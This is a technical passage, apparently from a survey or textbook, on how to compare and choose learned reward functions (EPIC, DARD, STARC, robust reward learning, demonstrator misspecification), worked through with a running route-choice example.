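For the driver with weights (1,1), true returns run from 4 to 5, so the range is 1. Suppose the learned weights are (1.2,1), under which A, B and C earn 4.8, 5.6 and 4. A car that chooses between B and C by coin toss earns 4.8 on average under these weights, the same as A. An optimiser could therefore move from the coin toss to A, which reduces the true return from 4.5 to 4. The worst-case regret is 0.5, although a car that takes the best route for (1.2,1) loses no true return.

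### EPIC

Calculating regret requires finding good policies, which is expensive. Gleave and colleagues introduced a distance that avoids this, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It first removes potential shaping by replacing each reward with a standard member of its equivalence class:

C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)]

Here S and S′ are independent random states and A is a random action, from distributions that the researcher chooses. To see why this works, suppose R is nothing but a shaping term, γh(s′) − h(s), and let h̄ be the average of h over the random states. Then C(R) is

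γh(s′) − h(s) + γ(γh̄ − h(s′)) − (γh̄ − h(s)) − γ(γh̄ − h̄) = 0

The operation is linear in R, so adding a shaping term to any reward leaves the result unchanged.

The next step is to compute the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonicalised rewards over a set of moves called the coverage distribution. This removes positive scaling. Finally, the correlation becomes a distance:

EPIC = √((1 − ρ)/2)

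The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. It is a pseudometric, so it satisfies the triangle inequality. If the true reward is hard to query, a researcher can therefore compare learned rewards with a stand-in fitted to within a small distance ε of it, and each measured distance will be off by at most ε.

A small EPIC distance limits regret. If π* is optimal under the true reward R and π̂ under the learned one, then

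J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 16K‖R‖₂ · EPIC/(1 − γ)

K measures how well the coverage distribution represents the two policies. At every time step, the probability that either policy makes a given transition is at most K times that transition's probability under the coverage distribution. With uniform coverage, K is at most the number of states squared times the number of actions, or 40,000 for 100 states and four actions. A K this large makes the bound on regret loose, but the bound still guarantees that regret falls to zero with the distance if coverage is adequate.

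Gleave and colleagues measured the distance for several rewards in the maze, then trained policies in the same maze and in one with the wall moved. They collected moves from a random policy, an expert and a mixture of the two.

| Reward | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | EPIC, mixture | Return, same maze | Return, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
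| Regression on reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Pairwise comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

EPIC distinguishes the good learned rewards from the bad ones among the four, in both mazes and whichever moves it uses. Gleave and colleagues designed another reward, Mirage, to expose a weakness in the measure. Mirage equals the true reward except near one spot behind the wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Random movement rarely reaches that spot and the expert almost never does, so the distance is tiny. But a policy trained on Mirage heads straight for the spot, which would make K in the bound enormous.

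Rewards can also be compared by the correlation between their returns over whole episodes, which for linear rewards is the covariance-weighted cosine. Shaping changes a return by an amount that depends on the starting state, so when episodes start in different states, it can give this correlation almost any value. In a task where a point moves along a line, the distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.56 when measured by episode returns and less than 0.001 when measured by EPIC.

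EPIC doesn't use the environment's transition probabilities, so a single distance can apply to many environments, but it can be large when regret is small. Gleave and colleagues show that no distance that ignores the environment can guarantee that a large value means a large regret. In an environment where the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies earn the same return, so regret is always zero.

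### Leaving out impossible moves

EPIC's canonicalisation pairs states at random, so it evaluates rewards on moves that can't happen, such as a car jumping across the city. A learned reward may return almost anything there, because its training data contained nothing similar. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore changed the canonicalisation to use a model of the environment:

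C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S″) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S′,A,S″)]

Now S′ is a state that can follow s, and S″ is one that can follow s′. Shaping still cancels, and the correlation and conversion steps are unchanged. The resulting distance is called the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD).

Wulfe and colleagues compared EPIC and DARD in a game where an agent steers between bouncing balls to a goal. Policies trained on a reward fitted by regression did at least as well as policies trained on the true reward. Yet the EPIC distance between the two rewards was 0.690, almost as large as for an unrelated reward, while the DARD distance was 0.028. When they added impossible moves to the training data, the EPIC distance fell to 0.014, which is good evidence that such moves had caused the large distance. The game probably exaggerates the effect, though, because they chose input features that would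 behave badly on impossible moves.

The second test used a simulated robot arm. Policies earned 82.3 with a reward learned by regression and 32.8 with one learned from comparisons. EPIC wrongly placed the regression reward further from the true reward, at 0.182 against 0.165. DARD ranked the two correctly, but its distances of 0.050 and 0.064 barely reflect how different the policies were. Wulfe and colleagues also found that DARD works poorly when rewards change smoothly and time steps are short. All the moves available from a state then earn nearly the same reward, so noise in the learned reward dominates the comparison.

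### STARC

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, drop the aim of covering every environment. Their distances, whose name is short for Standardised Reward Comparison, apply to one environment with known or sampled dynamics, and have the form

d(R₁,R₂) = m(s(R₁), s(R₂)), where s(R) = c(R)/n(c(R))

The function c canonicalises a reward, the norm n removes its scale, and m measures the distance between the results. If c(R) is zero everywhere, it is not normalised. Unlike the canonicalisation in EPIC and DARD, c must remove S′-redistribution as well as shaping. As a result, two rewards have distance zero exactly when they rank all policies the same way in the given environment.

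One suitable c uses the value function V^π of any fixed policy π, for example one that acts at random:

c(R)(s,a,s′) = E[R(s,a,S′) + γV^π(S′)] − V^π(s)

The right-hand side is the advantage of action a under π, so this canonicalisation compares two rewards by how much better or worse each action is than the policy's average choice. It requires only estimating V^π and sampling moves, both standard in reinforcement learning.

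Skalse and colleagues call a distance d between rewards sound if, for some constant U, the worst-case regret is at most U·d for every pair of rewards, so a small distance guarantees low regret. They call it complete if, for some positive constant L, the worst-case regret is at least L·d for every pair, so low worst-case regret guarantees a small distance. Completeness also requires d to be zero between two rewards that each make all policies equally good. Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is both sound and complete when the numbers of states and actions are finite.

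They also prove that any two distances with both properties are the same up to constant factors. If d₁ is complete and d₂ is sound, then

L₁d₁ ≤ worst-case regret ≤ U₂d₂

so d₁ is at most U₂/L₁ times d₂. Exchanging the two distances gives a bound in the other direction. Skalse and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect to improve on STARC significantly. That is too strong for practical purposes, because the constants can be large, and two distances within a factor of ten of each other can still disagree about which of two learned rewards is better.

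Plain L2 distance is neither sound nor complete, because it depends on scale. Shrinking two opposite weight vectors makes the distance between them arbitrarily small, and scaling up one of two equivalent vectors makes the distance between them arbitrarily large.

The counterexample to EPIC's soundness uses redistribution. Suppose a traffic light is green half the time, whatever the driver does. Take a reward R and its opposite, −R, and to both add 10 for arriving on green and subtract 10 for arriving on red. This bonus averages to zero, so the two rewards still rank all policies in opposite orders, and the worst-case regret is as high as it can be. But sharing a large bonus makes the rewards highly correlated. If the canonicalised R has a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to the light, the correlation is 99/101 and the EPIC distance is 0.10. With a bonus of 100, the distance falls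 to 0.01.

This is consistent with EPIC's regret bound, which grows with the bonus because it is proportional to the size of the reward, ‖R‖₂. Skalse and colleagues argue that what matters is the share of the achievable return that a policy loses, which in this city is all of it. A defender of EPIC could reply that the two rewards would agree in a city where drivers can influence the lights. The choice between the measures depends on whether the researcher knows where the reward will be used.

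EPIC is not complete either. Suppose only one exit in the city gives any reward. One reward function gives 1 if the light beyond the exit is green and 0.1 if it is red, and another gives 0.1 for green and 1 for red. In any environment, both rank policies by the expected discounted number of times the driver takes that exit. Shaping and scaling can't turn one reward function into the other, so their EPIC distance is positive even though the regret is always zero.

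Skalse and colleagues apply DARD to a loop of three states with two rewards that differ only on impossible moves. They find a positive distance, but only because they include impossible moves when computing the correlation. If the correlation covers only moves that occur, as in the experiments by Wulfe and colleagues, the two rewards are identical on those moves. A more general concern remains, because S″ in the last term of DARD's formula follows s′ rather than S′, so that term can still involve an impossible move.

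### Angles between transformed weights

For linear rewards, canonicalisation acts on each feature separately:

c(w·φ) = w₁c(φ₁) + … + wₖc(φₖ)

A researcher can therefore canonicalise the features once and reuse them for any weights. Let ψ be the list of canonicalised features for a move, and let G be the sum of ψψᵀ over all moves. If n and m both use the L2 norm, the STARC distance depends only on the angle θ between the two canonicalised rewards:

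cos θ = ŵ·Gw* / √((ŵ·Gŵ)(w*·Gw*))

d = √(2(1 − cos θ))

The distance runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 2 for opposite ones. EPIC has the same form, but with a different G and a scale half as large.

The matrix G gives no weight to directions that can't affect behaviour. Take the feature for progress towards a goal, d(s) − γd(s′), where d(s) is now the distance from the goal. Its discounted sum from any state s is d(s) under every policy, so V^π(s) = d(s) and the canonicalised feature is

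d(s) − γd(s′) + γd(s′) − d(s) = 0

Suppose the true weights on fast road, scenic road and progress are (1,1,0) and the learned weights are (1,1,50). Their raw cosine is 0.03, which suggests that the two rewards are almost unrelated, but their STARC distance is exactly 0. The raw cosine can also make different rewards look similar. It is 0.999 for (1,1,50) and (1,−1,50), although one driver likes scenery and the other dislikes it.

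In the city with three routes, the driver makes a single choice. If π picks each route equally often, canonicalising a reward just subtracts the average return from each route's return. G is then three times the covariance matrix of the route features, and cos θ is the correlation that put (0.6,1) and (2,1.1) in the right order. Here are the results for w* = (1,1):

| Learned weights | Raw cosine | STARC distance | Regret of the best route under ŵ | Worst-case regret |
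|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5,5) | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1.2,1) | 0.996 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.50 |
| (3,2) | 0.981 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.80 |
| (2,1.1) | 0.960 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.95 |
| (0.6,1) | 0.970 | 1.10 | 1 | 1 |
| (−1,−1) | −1.000 | 2.00 | 1 | 1 |

For this driver, the worst-case regret is between 0.5 and 1.16 times the distance, whatever the learned weights are. But the ordinary regret is zero for (2,1.1), even though its distance from w* is nearly half the maximum. So the distance meets the third requirement only if "cost" means worst-case regret. Someone who trusts the planner to find the best route would reject good estimates by insisting on a small STARC distance. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of regret is fairly strong, and suggest that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances.

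### How well the distances predict regret

Skalse and colleagues tested 223 distances on random environments with 32 states, four actions and γ = 0.95. They generated 49,152 pairs of rewards and measured how well each distance correlated with regret, this time considering only optimal policies. With L2 norms, the correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC distance based on V^π. Using L1 norms raised the correlation for this STARC distance to 0.873.

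The choice of norm can matter more than the choice of canonicalisation. With two versions of the L∞ norm, which depends only on the largest entry, the correlation for EPIC's canonicalisation fell to 0.052. The STARC canonicalisation was still more reliable, and did better than EPIC's in 40 of 42 combinations of norm and metric. These environments were small enough for exact calculation, and their random rewards may not resemble a learner's errors.

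Skalse and colleagues ran a second test on a simulated robot arm with continuous states, where they had to estimate the distance from samples. They compared the true reward with four others.

| Other reward | Estimated distance | Exact distance |
|---|---|---|
| True reward with random shaping | 0.90 | 0 |
| True reward plus a second, lesser target | 1.26 | unknown |
| Random reward | 1.38 | about 1.41 if uncorrelated |
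| Negative of the true reward | 1.71 | 2 |

The order is as expected, but a reward equivalent to the true one appears to be almost halfway to its opposite. Skalse and colleagues attribute this to the absolute values in the estimate, which make all noise positive. That would explain why a distance of 0 was estimated as 0.90, but not why a distance of 2 was estimated as 1.71. Independent errors in the canonicalised rewards would explain both, because they weaken every correlation and so move every distance towards √2 ≈ 1.41. In either case, a researcher can't tell from an estimated distance of 0.9 whether a reward is safe to optimise, although comparing several estimates may still show which reward is best.

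More recently, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested four methods in which a language model writes a reward as code, trains a policy on it and revises the code. The tests covered ten robot manipulation tasks from the Meta-World benchmark and four tasks from the Gym MuJoCo benchmark, such as hopping and swimming, with ten repetitions of five rounds each. The study measured the EPIC distance from each round's best reward to the task's reference reward, which the language model never saw.

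The written rewards were much closer to the reference than random ones. On the Meta-World tasks, their average distance was 0.2 to 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. Revision did not bring them closer on the Meta-World tasks, where the distance fell significantly between the first and last rounds in only one of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in ten. Distance also barely predicted success. Its pooled rank correlation with benchmark score was −0.08 for the Meta-World tasks and +0.08 for the MuJoCo tasks, although it reached ±0.4 on individual tasks.

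These results do not refute EPIC's regret bound. The bound concerns return under the reference reward, whereas the benchmark used other measures, such as the share of attempts that completed the task or the distance the robot travelled. The bound also assumes optimal policies, but these policies trained for a limited number of steps. Shaping can make a reward much easier to learn from in that time, and EPIC ignores shaping by design. Coverage was also narrow because the moves came only from competent policies, the same weakness that Mirage exposed. In addition, a distance can separate good rewards from terrible ones, as in the maze, without correctly ranking rewards that are all fairly good. The study does show that a smaller distance to a hand-written reward is a poor reason to expect a better-trained robot.

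### Rankings instead of true weights

All of these distances require a true or reference reward, which researchers have in simulations but rarely elsewhere. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, instead compare a reward with a person's ranking of trajectories. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of agreement between rankings:

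(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only for the person. The coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

The driver with weights (1,1) ranks B first and A and C equal. The estimate (2,1.1) ranks the routes B, A, C, so P = 2, Q = 0 and Y₀ = 1, which gives a coefficient of 2/√6 ≈ 0.82. The estimate (0.6,1) ranks them C, B, A. It agrees with the driver about B and A but not about B and C, so its coefficient is 0. The coefficient correctly ranks the first estimate above the second, and computing it doesn't require knowing w*. But (1.2,1) and (3,2) also score 0.82, because the coefficient ignores how much better one route is than another.

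The person can also rank gambles, which reveals some of this missing information. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a reward function gives 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe drive and a 10% chance of a crash averages 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs of these four options, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant never changes the coefficient. In tasks that never end, shaping is certain to leave it unchanged only if the two trajectories or gambles in each pair have the same distribution of starting states.

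In one study, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners chose which of two reward functions better matched an expert's preferences. They picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time when they saw only the functions, 93% when they also saw the coefficients, and 95% when they saw a plot of the rankings as well. However, the "expert" ranking of 12 trajectories came from the same task score that the researchers used to judge the policies. The study therefore shows that people can use the coefficient when the ranking is correct, but it does not show how well the coefficient works with rankings by real experts.

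In *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, Wang, Ou and colleagues try to get a finer ranking from pairs of better and worse trajectories. They train one policy to imitate the worse trajectories, then improve it step by step until it behaves like the better ones. A candidate reward scores well if it ranks later policies above earlier ones.

The method assumes that an optimal expert produced all the better trajectories and that a single other policy produced all the worse ones, which ordinary comparison data won't satisfy. It also estimates the expert's action values, Q(s,a), from demonstrations alone. These estimates can't generally be exact, because anyone who knew the dynamics could then subtract γE[V(s′)] to obtain the true reward, which optimal demonstrations don't determine. The proof that each policy in the chain improves on the last requires exact values,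 so in practice the ranking is a heuristic.

### Low test error and high regret

The most common check on a learned reward is its error on held-out data. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a sufficiently low expected test error guarantees low worst-case regret. But they also prove that for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions under which a learned reward can have that error and still produce a policy with high regret. They call this an error-regret mismatch. The main cause is that optimisation changes which situations occur, so the policy ends up in situations that were rare in the data.

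For example, suppose the city has a fourth route with the same roads as B plus a toll tunnel. The driver gives the tunnel a weight of −10, so the route earns −5. A learner that has the road weights right but gives the tunnel a weight of +1 predicts 6. If one test trip in 1,000 uses the tunnel, the average error is only 11/1,000 = 0.011. But a car that optimises the learned reward takes the tunnel every day and loses 10 units each time.

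An average absolute error below 0.01 would have ruled this out. The tunnel looks better than B only if the learner's errors on those two routes add up to at least 10, and even if all of that error is on the rare tunnel route, it adds at least 0.01 to the average. The threshold shrinks as the tunnel becomes rarer in the data. If the tunnel accounted for one trip in a million, the average error would have to be below 0.00001.

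Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist when developers penalise the policy for moving away from the behaviour in the data, as they commonly do when training language models. Suppose the data contains A, B and C equally often, apart from the rare tunnel trips. Under the usual penalty, the car chooses each route in proportion to its frequency in the data multiplied by exp(learned return/λ). It takes the tunnel on less than 1% of trips at λ = 1, but on more than 98% at λ = 0.1.

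## Choosing among the remaining weights when the model of the human may be wrong

If a driver never errs and takes route B, their weight vector could point in any direction from 26.6° to 56.3°. A learner that has to return a single vector needs a rule for choosing one from this range, and the best rule depends on the error measure.

### A rule for each distance

Ng and Russell's heuristic picks the vector of length 1 under which B beats its closest rival by the widest margin. Turning the vector towards scenery raises B's lead over A and lowers its lead over C, so the smaller of the two leads is largest when they are equal, which happens at 45°.

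The middle of the wedge, 41.4°, gives the smallest worst-case angle, because no direction in the wedge is more than 14.9° away from it. It also maximizes a margin, but one measured as an angle rather than in return. Dividing each lead by the length of its feature difference gives the sine of the angle to one edge, and the smaller of the two angles is largest at 41.4°. The middle depends on the units of the features. If fast road is measured in hundreds of metres, the middle corresponds to 37.0° in the original units, whereas the direction with the widest margin in return stays at 45°.

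A Bayesian learner also has probabilities for the directions. If u is the true direction and û the chosen one, both of length 1, the expected cosine is

E[û·u] = û·E[u]

The expected cosine is largest when û points along E[u], so the learner should average the unit vectors and rescale the result to length 1. If all directions in the wedge are equally likely, the average also points to 41.4°. If the true direction has a 90% chance of being in the lower half of the wedge, the average moves to 35.5°. Choosing this direction maximizes the expected cosine but increases the worst-case angle to 20.8°.

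With any of these vectors, the learner chooses B while it is open, but if B closes, the learner has to choose between A and C. The table gives the losses for true weights of length 1, with all directions in the wedge equally likely.

| Choice once B closes | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.21 | 1.11 |
| Always C | 0.56 | 1.79 |
| A on 62% of trips, C on 38% | 0.34 | 0.68 |

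Expected return is linear in the weights, so the policy with the highest average return over the remaining weights is the one that is best for their average, which is to take route A every time. Someone who wants to protect against the worst case would do better to mix the two routes.

### Robust reward learning

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn this worst-case choice into a general framework. The feasible set contains every reward that fits the data. An application consists of the possible outputs x (such as policies, numbers or rewards) and a loss for each output under each possible true reward. The robust choice is the output that achieves

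min over x of [max over feasible R of loss(R, x)]

They call this value the uninformativeness of the data for the application. It is 0.68 when the data are perfect trips along B and the application is driving after B has closed. Most existing methods instead pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and optimise it as if it were the true one.

The framework also covers cases where the feasible rewards have different optimal outputs but one output is nearly optimal under all of them. In one example, the first reward gives 1 for action a₁ and 0 for a₂, and the second gives 1 − Δ for a₁ and 1 for a₂. Always taking a₁ loses at most Δ. The robust choice is to take a₁ with probability 1/(1 + Δ). At Δ = 0.1, this probability is 91% and the worst-case loss is 0.09. Lazzati and Metelli say that the robust choice is to take the two actions with equal probability, which is wrong unless Δ = 1, because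 doing so loses 0.5 if the first reward is true.

How hard it is to compute the robust choice depends on the application. The paper gives an algorithm, Rob-ReL, for estimating how much more one policy earns than another. It finds the largest and smallest differences, M and m, that any feasible reward allows and returns the midpoint, (M + m)/2, so the error is at most (M − m)/2. With enough data, the algorithm's worst-case error is within any chosen ε of the smallest achievable, with high probability, and the amount of data needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The proof requires a reward that satisfies every constraint by a positive margin. No reward can do this if the learner assumes a perfectly optimal demonstration, because the demonstrated policy would have to earn more than the best policy. The guarantee therefore covers demonstrations only if the learner allows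 them to be somewhat suboptimal.

In a small test, a simulated person called Alice valued passing a ball, a square and a triangle on a three-lane road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The learner received one demonstration and five comparisons, and had to estimate how much Alice preferred always steering right to always steering left. The true difference was 0.39. Across the feasible rewards, the difference ranged from −0.62 to 1.02, so Rob-ReL returned the midpoint, 0.2, with a maximum error of 0.82. An estimate from an arbitrary feasible reward could have been wrong by as much as 1.64. Because the range includes zero, the feedback did not establish which policy Alice preferred.

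If the output is itself a reward, the robust choice is the Chebyshev centre of the feasible set, the point that minimises the greatest distance to any member. For any distance that is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, choosing the centre instead of an arbitrary member can at most halve the worst-case error, as the middle of the wedge does. Regret does not satisfy these conditions, and choosing the centre can reduce worst-case regret to zero. For example, the zero vector is consistent with a trip along B but allows any route, whereas a vector inside the wedge always leads to B.

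The centre can even lie outside the feasible set. Suppose the feasible weights are all weighted averages of (1,1,1), (−1,1,1), (1,−1,1) and (1,1,−1), and the distance is the largest error in any single weight. The centre is then (0,0,0), which is outside the set and gives every route the same reward, so it can't be used to choose one. A small worst-case distance is useful only if the distance reflects what the reward is for.

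Keeping the whole set is better when even the robust choice could lose too much, because the set shows which questions are still worth asking. It is also better when nobody knows yet how the reward will be used, though Lazzati and Metelli suggest a single reward for that case, one that limits the worst-case error over all trajectories. With linear rewards, storing the whole set often takes little memory, since two inequalities describe the wedge for B. If a road closes, a car that stores them can make a new robust choice, while a car that stores only 41.4° will take A and has no record that C might be better.

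### Asking only questions that matter

The standard method chooses questions that reduce uncertainty about the weights as fast as possible, even though some of that uncertainty may not affect which route is best. Suppose B is about to close, all directions in the wedge are equally likely and the driver answers without error. The most informative question offers a choice between 0.88 km of fast road and 1 km of scenery, which splits the wedge in half at 41.4°. If the driver chooses scenery, the learner still doesn't know whether A or C is better. A choice between 1 km of each splits the wedge less evenly, at 45°, but either answer shows which route is better.

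The method in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* draws pairs of weight vectors, w and w′, from the learner's current distribution and picks the question that maximises

Σ E[P(q|w) P(q|w′) f(w,w′)] / E[P(q|w)]

where f is the user's chosen measure of similarity and the sum runs over the possible answers q. A pair counts heavily if both of its vectors make the answer likely, so the score is the expected similarity of the weights that remain plausible afterwards. The same draws serve for every candidate question. With the log of the updated probability of w as f, the method reduces to the standard one.

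All three experiments collected preferences in one setting and tested the learned reward in another. The first used linear rewards with 15 features, ten of which had a different distribution in the test setting. One version of the method was designed to predict answers to comparisons, and another to match the probabilities that the exponential rule assigns to a set of trajectories. Both clearly outperformed the standard method, and each did best on its own measure. In the second experiment, the queries were about where one robot arm should hold a spoon to feed a patient, and the learned reward was then used on a different arm. All three versions tested, including one based on EPIC, outperformed the standard method.

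The third experiment used Reddit comments on veterinary questions for learning and comments on philosophy for testing, with rewards linear in text features such as reading difficulty. By the end, the version that aimed to predict answers did better even on the other version's measure. The paper suggests that choosing questions one at a time, without planning ahead, may explain this.

In all three experiments, simulated people answered according to the exponential rule and picked the better option about 95% of the time. The learner assumed the same rule, so the experiments do not test what happens when people answer differently.

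### Which errors about the demonstrator are harmless

A learner can always narrow the set of weights by assuming more about the person. If it assumes that B is the driver's best route, 30° of directions remain. If it assumes only that B is within 0.5 of the best, for weights of length 1, the range widens to 51°. According to Lazzati and Metelli, a stronger assumption lowers the worst-case loss that the learner can calculate, but if the assumption is false, it adds an error that the learner can't calculate.

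A better rule for choosing among the remaining rewards cannot correct a false assumption about the human. Skalse and Abate point out that if one remaining reward is at distance ε from the true one, and no two remaining rewards are more than δ apart, then by the triangle inequality every remaining reward is at least ε − δ from the true one. When the remaining rewards are close together but far from the true one, the learner's choice among them makes little difference.

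They therefore examine which wrong assumptions about the demonstrator still lead to an equivalent reward. The table gives their results for unrestricted rewards. The exponential rule in its second row uses action values that assume all later choices are optimal, whereas a soft-optimal demonstrator allows for later mistakes.

| Assumed demonstrator | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ordering |
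|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Exponential rule with optimal later choices | Any, if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Wrong temperature only |
| Soft-optimal | Wrong temperature, and others with no simple description | Wrong temperature only |

For example, suppose a driver with weights (3,2) takes a random route on most mornings and the best one on the others. This driver takes B most often, and A and C equally often. A learner that assumes the exponential rule infers a multiple of (1,1). These weights correctly make B the best route, but they give A and C equal returns, while the driver's returns from them are 12 and 8. If B closes, a car using the learned weights may take C.

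Skalse and Abate state that if an error can be tolerated for unrestricted rewards, it can also be tolerated for any restricted class. Their proof takes for granted that if some reward explains the behaviour under the assumed model, then some reward in the class does too. This can fail for linear rewards. Suppose the city has a fourth route with 2 km of fast road and 2.8 km of scenic road. For a driver with weights (2,3), its reward is 12.4, compared with 12 for B and C and 8 for A. The driver picks at random on 80% of trips and otherwise takes the best route, so the fourth route accounts for 40% of trips and the others for 20% each. No weights reproduce these frequencies under the exponential rule. At λ = 1, the best-fitting weights are about (0.33,0.38), which wrongly rank B first, even though the same error would be harmless for unrestricted rewards.

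Errors about the discount factor or the transition probabilities are more serious. For unrestricted rewards, Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny error in either can lead to a very different reward. For the discount factor, the cause is potential shaping. The driver's reward may contain a large shaping term that has no effect at the driver's discount factor, and the learned reward may contain one that has no effect at the assumed discount factor. Whatever discount factor the car uses later, at least one of these terms can change the ranking of policies. For example, a weight of 50 on the progress feature d(s) − 0.9d(s′) has no effect at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.91 it makes staying parked worth 19 more than driving to the goal.

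A linear reward does not have this problem if no combination of its features is a shaping term. For example, the two drivers both give weight 1 to the coast road and weight 1 to mornings on the coast, and their discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5. If the learner uses 0.51 for the second discount factor, it infers weights of 0.98 and 1.03, so a small error changes the weights only slightly. If it uses 0.8, it infers −1.7 and 4, which wrongly implies that the drivers dislike the road.

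Equivalence classes only separate harmless errors from harmful ones, whereas a distance between rewards measures how harmful an error is. Skalse and Abate find the reward that would make the assumed demonstrator behave as the real one does, then measure its distance from the true reward. The driver with weights (3,2) who often picks at random behaves like an exponential driver with weights (1,1), and the STARC distance between these vectors is 0.83 out of a possible 2. If rewards are unrestricted, any error in the discount factor, however small, can make the distance reach half its maximum.

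Weak preferences are also easy to misidentify. At λ = 1, a driver with weights (0.01,0.01) takes B on 33.6% of trips, and one with weights (−0.01,−0.01) takes it on 33.1%. The drivers have opposite preferences, but a small error in the observed frequencies could make one look like the other. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward has this weakness, unless the learner rules out very small rewards.

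### Features that are missing or confounded

The feature list is also part of the model, and a learner can predict people's answers very well even when it chooses the wrong features. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained nonlinear reward models on 52,326 simulated preferences for each of three robot tasks. The inputs contained all the information needed to compute the true reward. The table compares policies trained on the learned and true rewards.

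| Task | Accuracy on test preferences | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards scored the bad policies above the good ones, so poor optimisation does not explain the failures. In the feeding task, the bad policy scored 277 and the good one 124. The spoon nearly always approached from in front of the patient in the training data. The model learned to reward a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth, rather than a smaller absolute difference, so it gave even higher rewards for moving the spoon behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun.

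A linear learner can make the same mistake. If every trajectory stays in front of the face, the signed and absolute differences are equal, so preferences cannot determine which one matters. Including a few trajectories behind the head makes the weights identifiable in principle, but the result then depends on those few trajectories.

Irrelevant inputs also made the learned policy worse. In the reaching task, joint angles and speeds do not affect the true reward. When Tien and colleagues removed them from the input, the policy improved drastically, and the more of them they left in, the worse it became. Accuracy on held-out preferences was a poor indicator of policy quality, and in some cases higher accuracy went with a worse policy.

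### People who are still learning

The models so far assume that the driver already knows what each route is worth. A newcomer to the city has to learn this, and their early trips may reflect mistaken beliefs instead of preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who sees such a person's choices but never the rewards.

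Their weaker assumption is that the person has no regret in the long run, meaning that the average loss per step, compared with the best policy, shrinks to zero. The observer can then learn what to do by copying the person's latest choice. For a single repeated decision with rewards between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is at most one unit more than the person's. But the observer may never learn the reward itself. For example, a driver who takes B from the first day has no regret under any weights in the wedge, so the observer can't tell which of those weights are the driver's.

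The stronger assumption is that the person follows the exponential rule, using reward estimates that converge to the truth. The observer can then recover the rewards from the logarithms of the choice frequencies over all trips so far, if λ is known and a convention fixes the added constant. If the person's total error over T trips grows like √T, so does the observer's, apart from a logarithmic factor, so the average error shrinks towards zero. The bound is looser if the person rarely takes some of the options.

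The early trips can still distort the estimate for some time. Suppose a driver with true weights (1,1) and λ = 1 sees no value in scenery for the first 50 trips and chooses by (1,0), then discovers its value and chooses by (1,1). After 100 trips, the expected frequencies give estimated weights of (0.61,0.25), which make A the best route. After 1,000 trips, the estimate is (0.94,0.90), which makes B the best.

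Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open whether a good guarantee exists for predicting the best choice of this second kind of person. A rough guarantee follows from their result for a single repeated decision. If no estimated reward is off by more than e, the option with the highest estimated reward is at most 2e worse than the true best.

### A unique answer and a correct one

A learner can find a unique answer that is wrong. Suppose it uses regression to estimate a driver's weights from the driver's ratings of routes. Fast roads have a toll of 0.5 per kilometre, and the driver's true weights on fast road, scenic road and tolls are (1,1,−1). The driver rates each route without error, but the learner's feature list omits tolls.

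| Route | Fast road (km) | Scenic road (km) | Toll (not recorded) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Least squares gives the weights (0.5,1). They are the only weights that reproduce every rating exactly, and more ratings of the same routes would not change them. They also rank the right route, C, highest. But the weight on fast road combines the driver's liking for speed with a dislike of tolls. If the city abolishes tolls, B becomes the best route, with a return of 5. The learned weights still rank C highest, though its return is 4.

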